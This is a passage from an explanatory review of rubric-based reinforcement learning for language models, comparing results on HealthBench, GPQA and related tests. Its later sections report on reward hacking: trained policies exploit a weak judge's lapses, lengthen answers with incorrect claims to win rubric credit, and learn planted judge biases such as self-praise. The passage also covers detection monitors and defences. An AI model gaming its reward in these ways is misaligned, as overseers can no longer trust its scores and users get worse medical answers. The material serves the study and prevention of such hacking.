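| Question-specific rubric, implicit aggregation | 31.2% | 37.6% |

The abstract reports relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond compared with overall ratings. The scores in the table give the best rubric a relative gain over the plain rating of 22% on HealthBench and 8% on GPQA-Diamond. The 31% may be the largest gain on one of HealthBench's five separate scales, such as accuracy or completeness.

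The rating that used the reference answer is a fairer baseline, because the rubrics also drew on that answer. The rubric's advantage over it shrinks to 2.3 points on HealthBench and 1.1 points on GPQA-Diamond, or about two questions out of 198. Gunjal and colleagues give 95% confidence intervals for GPQA-Diamond, based on ten runs of the test with the answer options in different orders. These intervals do not include the variation between training runs, which could easily change the score by two questions.

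The researchers repeated the medical training with four different judges, using either implicit rubric scores or plain ratings from each. The rubric-trained policy was ahead by 2.6 points with GPT-4o-mini, and by 0.8, 0.1 and 4.7 points with Qwen judges of 32, 14 and 7 billion parameters. They conclude that rubrics help small judges most. The result for the 7-billion judge fits that conclusion, but the 14-billion judge showed the smallest gap of all. The irregular gaps suggest that a difference of a point or two between single runs means little. Still, the rubric-trained policy was ahead with all four judges, which is some evidence that rubrics have a real benefit over plain ratings.

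GPT-4o-mini both supplied the training reward and scored the HealthBench responses, so a policy could have raised its HealthBench score by learning to write responses that GPT-4o-mini rates highly. That would not help on GPQA-Diamond, which is multiple-choice, so GPQA-Diamond also provides a check that HealthBench cannot.

### Why the generic criteria did badly

The generic rubric gave equal weight to correctness, completeness, conciseness and usefulness. Training with it left the GPQA-Diamond score unchanged and produced by far the lowest HealthBench score of any trained policy. Gunjal and colleagues attribute this to the rubric's lack of question-specific detail. Jia and colleagues' generic judge also failed to raise accuracy on questions about images.

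Missing detail cannot fully explain the generic rubric's result, because the plain rating also lacked detail yet scored 25.5% on HealthBench, twice as high. The scoring scale may also have mattered, since four equally weighted yes-or-no criteria allow only five different rewards. If the judge found most completions correct, complete, concise and useful, all 16 completions in many groups would have received the same reward, and those groups would have produced no update. A rating from 1 to 10 can still separate a good response from a slightly better one.

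The conciseness criterion, which made up a quarter of the reward, could also have hurt, because a short response has less room for the facts and warnings that physicians look for. Training with only the other three criteria would test this.

### What the reference answer contributes

Gunjal and colleagues compared sources of rubrics by training on about 3,500 HealthBench conversations and testing on 1,000 others. Four of their results separate the effect of the rubric from the effect of the reference answer.

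| | Without reference answer | With reference answer |
|---|---|---|
| Overall rating | 23.9% | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a language model | 32.0% | 35.9% |

Adding a reference answer to the plain rating raised the score by 7.8 points, adding a rubric instead raised it by 8.1, and adding both raised it by 12.0. The combined gain is less than the sum of the separate gains, so the rubric and the reference answer seem to supply some of the same information. The paper says that even its weakest rubric significantly surpassed the rating with a reference answer, but the difference was 0.3 points and the paper gives no confidence interval for it.

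Training with rubrics written by physicians led to a score of 34.8%, about the same as the 35.9% for synthetic rubrics with reference answers. This is surprising because physicians also wrote the test's criteria, which should have given their rubrics an advantage if the policies had mainly learned the rubrics' style. The result suggests that developers can use good reference answers instead of writing criteria by hand, which is much slower. Training the model to imitate the expert answers directly led to a score of only 20.4%.

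Stronger models did not reliably write better rubrics. Without reference answers, rubrics from GPT-4o led to a score of 34.2%, while those from Qwen models with 7, 32 and 72 billion parameters led to 31.9%, 31.1% and 32.7%. The smallest Qwen model is the same size as the policy. Giving o3-mini the reference answer raised the score from 32.4% to 35.9%, a gain of 3.5 points, compared with a gap of 3.1 points between the best and worst of the other rubric writers.

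Later rubric training has reached much higher HealthBench scores. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *RubricHub*, report 69.3% for a 14-billion-parameter model, above GPT-5. When every completion in a group gets the same rubric reward, *ConRub-Med* (2026) uses a judge to compare the completions in pairs. A verdict counts only if it stays the same when the judge sees the pair in the opposite order. On the harder part of HealthBench, a model trained this way on 5,166 prompts scored 39.0%, while one trained with an earlier method on 28,000 prompts scored 37.3%. But HealthBench is itself a set of rubrics, so higher scores there don't show how the training affects performance on exam questions.

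### Rubrics against an accuracy reward

Many of the science questions had a known answer, so an accuracy reward would have been easy to apply to them. Without a comparison to training with that reward, it is unclear from the GPQA-Diamond results whether the policy learned anything from the rubric that it would not have learned from having its answers checked.

Bi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reward and Guidance through Rubrics*, compared three rewards on similar material. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on about 10,000 questions from subjects including physics, chemistry and finance. The first reward came from a program that checked the final answer, the second from a judge that rated the response against a reference answer, and the third from a rubric specific to each question. OpenAI's o3 wrote the rubrics from reference solutions, and Qwen3-32B applied them.

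| Model | Test | Accuracy reward | Overall rating | Rubric reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | GPQA-Diamond | 35.4% | 34.8% | 36.4% |
| 7B | GPQA | 32.7% | 32.6% | 35.5% |
| 7B | SciBench physics | 38.3% | 44.5% | 45.8% |
| 7B | MMLU (general knowledge) | 73.3% | 71.5% | 71.0% |
| 7B | Average of 12 tests | 52.3% | 52.7% | 53.7% |
| 3B | GPQA-Diamond | 27.3% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| 3B | Average of 12 tests | 42.9% | 43.4% | 43.6% |

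On GPQA-Diamond, the larger model answered two more questions correctly with the rubric than with the accuracy reward, and the smaller model answered one more. Average scores were also slightly higher with the rubric. The untrained 7B model averaged 44.6%, and training raised that by 7.7 points with the accuracy reward and 9.1 with the rubric. Bi and colleagues reported the best of several checkpoints for each reward, which inflates all the scores somewhat.

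The large gain on SciBench physics probably has little to do with the criteria, because the overall rating produced most of it. Both the rubric reward and the overall rating used a language-model judge, while the accuracy reward used a program made for checking mathematics, which may have rejected correct answers that included units or were written in words. If so, part of the rubric's advantage comes from more flexible answer checking, and an accuracy reward with the same judge might have closed much of the gap.

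The rubrics combined factual criteria, which covered the final answer and intermediate results, with process criteria, which covered the necessary steps and the logic. Bi and colleagues gave the full reward to any completion that met all the factual criteria, so that a policy could find its own route to the answer. The process criteria counted only if a completion failed a factual criterion. Models trained with the factual criteria alone averaged 53.5% on the 12 tests, compared with 53.7% for those trained with the full rubrics. Partial credit for intermediate results therefore explains nearly all of the benefit here, although the reward rule gave the process criteria little chance to contribute.

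Bi and colleagues improved results further by also using the same rubrics as feedback. The policy writes seven completions, and if the best one misses some criteria, the policy receives a list of the missed criteria and writes an improved version, which is included in training as the eighth completion. The 7B model's average rose to 55.8%, and its GPQA-Diamond score to 38.9%. The 2.1-point gain over the rubric reward alone is larger than the rubric reward's gain over the accuracy reward.

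This experiment also left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, the step that amplified small differences between wrong answers in the physics study. That may be part of the reason the rubric did no harm here.

### Medical questions with one right answer

*Ontology Concept Overlap as a Training Signal* (2026) tests a simpler combination of criteria on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. The reward combines a judge's score with a measure of how much the medical concepts in the response overlap with those in the reference answer. Phi-3-mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter model, answered 70.0% of the questions correctly after this training and 68.0% after supervised fine-tuning, in which it imitated example answers. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −3 to +7 percentage points.

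Word overlap between the responses and the reference answers rose much more clearly, by 39%. The paper takes this as a sign that responses contain more correct clinical content, which exact answer matching misses. That may be true, but a reward for matching concepts would also encourage a policy to mention more of the expected terms whether or not it understood the case better. The concept reward alone lowered accuracy to 59.2%, and the judge's score alone gave 66.7%, so neither criterion was enough on its own. With a 7-billion-parameter model, reinforcement learning collapsed in every configuration, while supervised fine-tuning reached 77.5%.

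*MetaRubric* (2026) reports larger gains on PubMedQA, a test about medical research with a fixed set of possible answers. Its method raised accuracy over GRPO with a fixed judge by 6.0 points for Qwen3-4B, 6.8 for Qwen3-8B and 20.4 for a small Gemma model. These figures measure the benefit of improving the judge's reward during training, not the benefit of a rubric over an accuracy reward. They suggest that weak judging during training can substantially lower a model's accuracy, even on a test that can be scored without a judge.

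### Rubrics from technical documents

The largest gains on GPQA come from an experiment whose training questions had little in common with an exam. In *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026) used GPT-oss 120B to turn roughly 100,000 documents from the US Office of Scientific and Technical Information into about as many questions, each with a source passage and a rubric of 5 to 10 weighted criteria. The policy, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, saw only the question, while the judge, GPT-oss 20B, also saw the passage and the rubric.

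On questions held back from training, the model earned 26.1% of the available reward before training and 71.7% afterwards. A version that had instead learned to imitate answers based on the same documents earned 41.8%. The same judge scored the training and the test, and each criterion includes a list of expected keywords, so some of the rise could come from packing more technical terms into each response. (Whether a stronger judge would confirm such gains is a separate problem.)

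The researchers, whose work is in the ICML 2026 conference programme, then gave the model four tests that did not come from the documents. The last column shows the gains as numbers of questions, assuming the tests are their standard sizes.

| Test | Before | After | Additional right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 84.53% | 85.44% | 12 of 1,319 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 50.06% | 52.88% | 141 of 5,000 |
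| GPQA | 25.22% | 33.93% | 39 of 448 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 24.24% | 32.32% | 16 of 198 |

The gain on GSM8K is small enough to be chance, but the gains on MATH and GPQA are too large to attribute to chance in which questions were chosen. If the two models' answers were independent, gaps that large would each appear by chance less than 1% of the time. GPQA-Diamond is part of GPQA, so its result is not a separate confirmation. The researchers chose the final checkpoint by its rubric score, so the test scores did not influence the choice, as they did in several of the other experiments.

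Bhattarai and colleagues think the model learned general habits, such as using terms precisely and justifying each step, and that these help most on tests that resemble technical questions. The starting scores on GPQA allow a simpler explanation. The untrained model did no better than the 25% expected from guessing among four options, even though it could solve half of the MATH problems. It may have known very little graduate-level science, or it may often have failed to state its choice in a form that the scoring program recognised, and training made its answers easier for the program to read. Counting the responses from which the program could extract no answer would help decide between these explanations.

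The researchers also offer a statistical reason to score criteria separately. Suppose the judge's errors on different criteria are independent and equally large. The variance of the error in the total reward is then the variance for one criterion divided by

$$M_{\text{eff}} = \frac{(w_1 + w_2 + \dots + w_k)^2}{w_1^2 + w_2^2 + \dots + w_k^2}$$

With seven equal weights, $M_{\text{eff}}$ is 7, and the typical error shrinks to 38% of its size for a single criterion. With the four weights in the ureter example, $M_{\text{eff}}$ is about 3.5, and the error shrinks to 53%. But the halo effect makes a judge's errors correlated, so they do not average out. In the experiments of Gunjal and colleagues, a single overall score based on the rubric did slightly better than the weighted sum of separate scores, so averaging out errors cannot have mattered much there.

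The experiment consists of one training run, with no accuracy reward or overall rating for comparison. The model that imitated answers took only the rubric test, so its GPQA score is unknown. If that score had also risen to about 34%, the cause would be the scientific material rather than the rubrics. Most of the questions have no single right answer, so an accuracy reward would not suit them, but the judge could give an overall rating using the same passage. In Gunjal and colleagues' experiments, a rating with access to the reference answer came within about a point of the best rubric on GPQA-Diamond.

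## When the rubric score rises and the work does not improve

Bhattarai and colleagues used the same judge to train their model and to measure its gain in rubric score, and the reasoning scores in the physics logs have the same weakness. A rubric score can rise because the responses are better, because the policy has learned which mistakes the judge overlooks, or because the rubric leaves out something important. Researchers tried to distinguish these causes in several experiments from 2026, mostly using open-ended questions in medicine and science.

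### One judge for training, three for checking

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 scientific questions, each with its own rubric. For each subject, they trained one policy with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and another with the stronger GPT-oss 120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then applied the same rubrics to the same responses, so any gap between the training judge's score and the panel's comes from the judging, not the rubric.

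Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit and calculated the share that all three panel members rejected. They call this share the exploitation rate.

| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-oss 120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

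The share of new credits that are wrong can rise even if the judge makes no more mistakes than before. If 40 new credits are right and 26 are wrong, the share is 39%. If the policy then improves more slowly, so that only 14 new credits are right and 26 are again wrong, the share is 65%.

The panel's scores are clearer evidence. In the medical run, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 350, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450, while the training score from GPT-4o-mini kept rising. The policy did get better at meeting the rubric and kept most of that gain, but the late rise in the training score did not reflect further improvement.

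HealthBench scores, which GPT-4.1 assigned, followed a similar pattern. The policy trained with GPT-4o-mini rose from 21.4% to a peak of 29.3% at step 200, then ended at 27.7%. The one trained with GPT-oss 120B ended at 31.6%, close to its peak. (Mahmoud and colleagues write that the first policy lost 25% of its gain, but the loss calculated from their scores is 19%.) Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, had the same problem, and their exploitation rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

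Both training judges made the same kinds of mistakes, though GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many. They gave full credit when a response met just part of a criterion, counted claims that the response only implied, and accepted a related statement in place of the exact one.

The panel also makes mistakes. Its members scored between 79.4 and 81.3 on macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for passed and failed criteria, when their verdicts were compared with those of medical and science experts. GPT-oss 120B scored 80.2 and 80.1, so it agreed with the experts about as well as the panel members did. When the panel rejects credit that GPT-oss 120B gave, it is unclear which of them is wrong, and the rates of 15% to 28% may overstate that judge's errors. GPT-4o-mini scored lower, at 76.3 and 74.5, so the panel's rejections are stronger evidence that it made errors.

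Running three frontier models at every checkpoint is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also looked for a measure they could compute from the policy itself. They had the policy write responses with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less probable those responses were without the rubric. As this difference shrank, the panel's score rose, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97 within each run. The difference reached its minimum within 100 steps of the panel's highest score, so that minimum might signal when to stop training.

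In the same test, the untrained model scored 0.75 on the medical questions with the rubric in its prompt and 0.25 without it. No trained model reached 0.75 without seeing the rubric. Much of what rubric training teaches may therefore be which points to include, rather than new medical knowledge.

### Rubrics that reward adding more

A judge can apply a rubric correctly and still reward a worse answer. To test for this, Mahmoud and colleagues showed the panel pairs of medical answers, one from the untrained model and one from the policy trained with GPT-oss 120B. The panel chose the trained policy's answer on 85.8% of prompts when it had the rubric, but chose the untrained model's answer on 78.4% when it did not. The table shows the average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7.

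| Quality | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The likely reason is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewards including something, such as a list of symptoms or advice to see a doctor, while less than 9% rewards avoiding a fault, such as a false claim. During training, the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters and contained more claims, including more incorrect ones.

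The panel's instructions probably enlarged the effect, because they required judges to pay special attention to factual errors and to rate a long list with several mistakes below a shorter, fully accurate answer. This standard is sensible for medical advice, but it penalizes the change that training produced. The preference for the untrained model's answers was also weaker on HealthBench. Among prompts with a clear majority both with and without the rubric, the panel chose those answers 82% of the time on the researchers' own questions and 57% on HealthBench when judging without the rubric.

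In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), one judge scored the same medical answers on two sets of criteria. The first set resembles the training rubrics. Physicians wrote the second set, which was not used in training and includes criteria such as whether an urgent referral is easy to find in the answer. After rubric training, Qwen3-4B's score rose from 26.6 to 32.1 on the first set but fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on the second.

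The paper attributes much of the fall to adding up the scores for each criterion, because a policy can make up for a missed decision by collecting easy points elsewhere. In edits to the untrained model's answers, naming one more specific item raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. When the researchers grouped the same criteria and gave credit only if every criterion in a group was met, training recovered about a third of the loss. Having the judge score the whole list at once (a form of implicit aggregation) recovered nearly 40%.

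Exam accuracy followed neither score closely. After medical rubric training, MedQA accuracy fell from 65.2% to 62.6% for the 4-billion-parameter model and stayed at about 69% for an 8-billion-parameter model. After training on science rubrics, GPQA-Diamond accuracy rose from 41.1% to 44.7% for the smaller model and from 42.9% to 49.8% for the larger. An accuracy test alone can miss the harm from training on a rubric, because open-ended medical answers can become much worse by the physicians' criteria with little effect on exam results.

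### Planting a bias in the judge

In ordinary training, nobody knows the true quality of each response, so it is hard to say when hacking begins. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, dealt with this by adding a known bias to the judge. They describe a judge's score as a sum:

$$J = r_{\text{true}} + B + \epsilon$$

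Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is the true quality of the response, $B$ is the effect of the judge's biases, and $\epsilon$ is random error. A bias always rewards the same feature, so a policy can learn to produce that feature, whereas random error varies from one response to the next. Under the paper's definition, hacking occurs when $B$ rises on average and $r_{\text{true}}$ does not.

The experiments used an ordinary judge's score as a proxy for true quality, and a second judge added 0.5 if it found a chosen feature in the response. The table shows the effect on an invented group of four completions in which only D has the feature.

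| Completion | Quality | Score with the bonus | Advantage without the bonus | Advantage with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.41 | 0.58 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.00 | −0.96 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.00 | −0.96 |
| D | 0.4 | 0.9 | −1.41 | 1.35 |

The worst completion now has the highest advantage. If all four completions had the feature, the bonus would cancel out and the advantages would return to their original values.

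Wang and colleagues planted four biases, each in a separate run: toward certain words, a friendly closing tone, praise of the response itself, and a fixed format. They trained Qwen3-4B on instruction following and on HealthBench medical questions, and hacking appeared in six of the eight combinations of bias and task. It began as early as step 68, for tone on the medical questions, and as late as step 478, for self-praise in instruction following. Within each task, hacking began sooner when the favored feature had occurred more often in good responses early in training. Rewarding good responses also reinforces the features that accompany them, and the bonus then makes the favored feature even more common.

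Hacking also lowered scores on outside benchmarks. Training with the ordinary judge alone raised the HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4. With the planted biases for words and tone, the score rose only to 44.4 and 43.2, respectively, and with the bias for self-praise it fell to 36.1.

Wang and colleagues identify the onset steps from the gap between the biased and ordinary scores, together with how common the feature is among high-scoring responses. The gap equals 0.5 times the share of responses that received the bonus, so it shows when the feature became common, which is not necessarily when quality stopped improving. The ordinary judge also only approximated true quality. When two of the researchers scored a sample of responses by hand, their scores differed from the judge's by an average of 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1.

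The researchers then tested whether an AI agent could find the onset of hacking from the training logs, without seeing the ordinary score or the planted bias. Their agent compared early and late responses, formed a hypothesis about what had changed, and searched for the step where the change began. The best version found all six onsets with an average error of 20 steps, mostly because it placed one gradual onset 82 steps late. General-purpose coding agents also detected hacking in all six runs but dated it less accurately. Simpler monitors, which read a few responses at 16 fixed steps and judged each step separately, missed three of the six.

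All six test runs contained hacking, so the results don't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm. The agent also sometimes found the right step but misidentified the problem. In one self-praise run, a version of the agent came within a step of the onset but described the problem as a formatting template.

### Dropping criteria at random

If a policy hacks a rubric because the same criteria earn credit at every step, changing the criteria might help. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) removed a random part of each rubric at every training step but always kept at least three criteria. They scored all completions for a question on the same remaining criteria so that the rewards stayed comparable.

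They trained Qwen3 models of three sizes with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, then tested them with a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much per token. Models trained on medical questions were tested on HealthBench-Hard, and models trained on science questions were tested on ResearchQA, a set of research questions with rubrics. The table shows the average score from the stronger judge between steps 400 and 600.

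| Test | Model size | No dropout | About 30% | About 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench-Hard | 8B | 28.2% | 29.2% | 30.1% |
| HealthBench-Hard | 4B | 23.2% | 23.9% | 26.2% |
| HealthBench-Hard | 1.7B | 16.3% | 18.0% | 16.3% |
| ResearchQA | 8B | 50.4% | 56.8% | 57.4% |
| ResearchQA | 4B | 41.6% | 47.0% | 43.7% |
| ResearchQA | 1.7B | 34.4% | 36.8% | 37.8% |

The largest gains from dropout are 3.0 percentage points on HealthBench-Hard, for the 4B model, and 7.0 on ResearchQA, for the 8B model. The HealthBench-Hard gain did not recur when Yang and colleagues repeated the 4B medical training with 50% dropout. The second run scored 23.1%, about the same as without dropout. Nearly all the other results come from single runs. The consistent gains on ResearchQA are more convincing than any one medical result.

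Dropout slowed the decline but did not prevent it. Without dropout, the 8B model's ResearchQA score peaked at 67.5% near step 200 and then fell by 21.5 points. With 50% dropout, it peaked at 69.8% and then fell by 16.4 points. Stopping either run at its peak would have helped more than dropout did, but someone who sees only the training judge's score would not know when to stop.

Yang and colleagues recommend dropping 30% to 50% of the criteria. In their tests of different dropout rates on medical questions, 50% scored best and 60% scored below no dropout, perhaps because too little of the rubric remained. But 20% did slightly better than 40%, so the evidence for an exact range is weak.

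A simple example shows why dropout could help. Suppose a rubric has ten equally weighted criteria and dropout removes five at random at each step. In one group, half the completions use a stock structure that meets one extra criterion, and all are otherwise equal. Those completions earn a higher reward only when that criterion remains, which is half the time. In another group, half the completions are better on five criteria. Dropout removes all five only once in 252 times, so the better completions almost always earn more. Without dropout, GRPO would give equally large advantages in both groups at every step.

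Dropout gives weaker protection when criteria repeat each other. If two criteria measure the same thing and each has a 50% chance of removal, both are removed only 25% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried grouping similar criteria and removing each group together. In six comparisons, grouped dropout scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout, though the 2.8-point gain is over the weaker of the two 4B medical runs.

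Dropout needs no extra calls to the judge, and the 8B model's score on the full medical training rubric fell only from 98.0% to 97.6%. The main drawback is that essential criteria also disappear at random. The medical rubrics had about 30 criteria on average, so most requirements remained at each step. But the physics rubric has only five criteria, and removing two at random would remove answer correctness from the reward 40% of the time.

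Another approach is to repair the rubric before training starts. In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a language model write flawed answers that met every criterion, then revise the rubric until it caught them. On nine sets of paired answers, the repaired rubrics ranked the better answer higher 77.1% of the time on average, 3.1 percentage points more than the best competing method. Policies trained with the repaired rubrics had the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons and the highest average score on HealthBench-Hard, whose physician-written criteria were not used in training. These results are encouraging, but the experiment did not directly measure whether hacking became rarer. The same language model also wrote the flawed answers, confirmed the flaws and revised the rubric, so the rubric could still miss flaws that the model could not detect.

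### Checking a claim of better reasoning

These experiments support four checks on a claim that training improved reasoning. The easiest is to re-score the responses with a judge not used in training, preferably a stronger one from another model family. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), a gain passed this check when two outside judges, working without the rubric, both rated the trained system's answers higher by about one point out of 100.

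A single outside judge may not be enough to show whether answers improved. When *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* compared science answers from before and after rubric training, one judge chose the untrained model's answer 1.2% of the time and another chose it 90.3% of the time, though either result alone would have seemed conclusive. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that policies can also learn to mislead judges that were not used in their training, including GPT-4.1.

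The responses should answer questions that the policy has not trained on. The science training set in *Rubric Dropout* drew on ResearchQA and included 335 of the 703 test questions, so the paper reports results only on the other 368. Testing at several points during training also helps, because a single test at the end can miss an earlier peak.

To reveal a fault that the rubric doesn't cover, an evaluation needs criteria that were absent from the reward. Changing the judge or the questions is not enough. If a physics reward gives credit for naming the right law, for example, the evaluation could include a criterion for applying that law correctly to the values in the picture. Criteria for false or irrelevant statements are particularly useful when training has made the responses longer.

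Finally, people should mark a sample of the trained policy's own responses. Mahmoud and colleagues compared their panel with experts on answers from older GPT-4 models. This shows that the panel is competent in general, but not that it can judge responses shaped by rubric training. In the mathematics experiment, people marked the trained policies' solutions, and the improvement in soundness looked much smaller than in the headline scores. The markers should not know which model wrote a response. Wang and colleagues hid the training step and the reward from the markers when they audited how visible the planted features were.

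The sample also has to be large enough. If people mark 100 solutions from each of two models and about half are sound, the difference between the models has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so a real improvement of 5 points could easily go unnoticed. With 400 solutions from each, the standard error is about 3.5 points.
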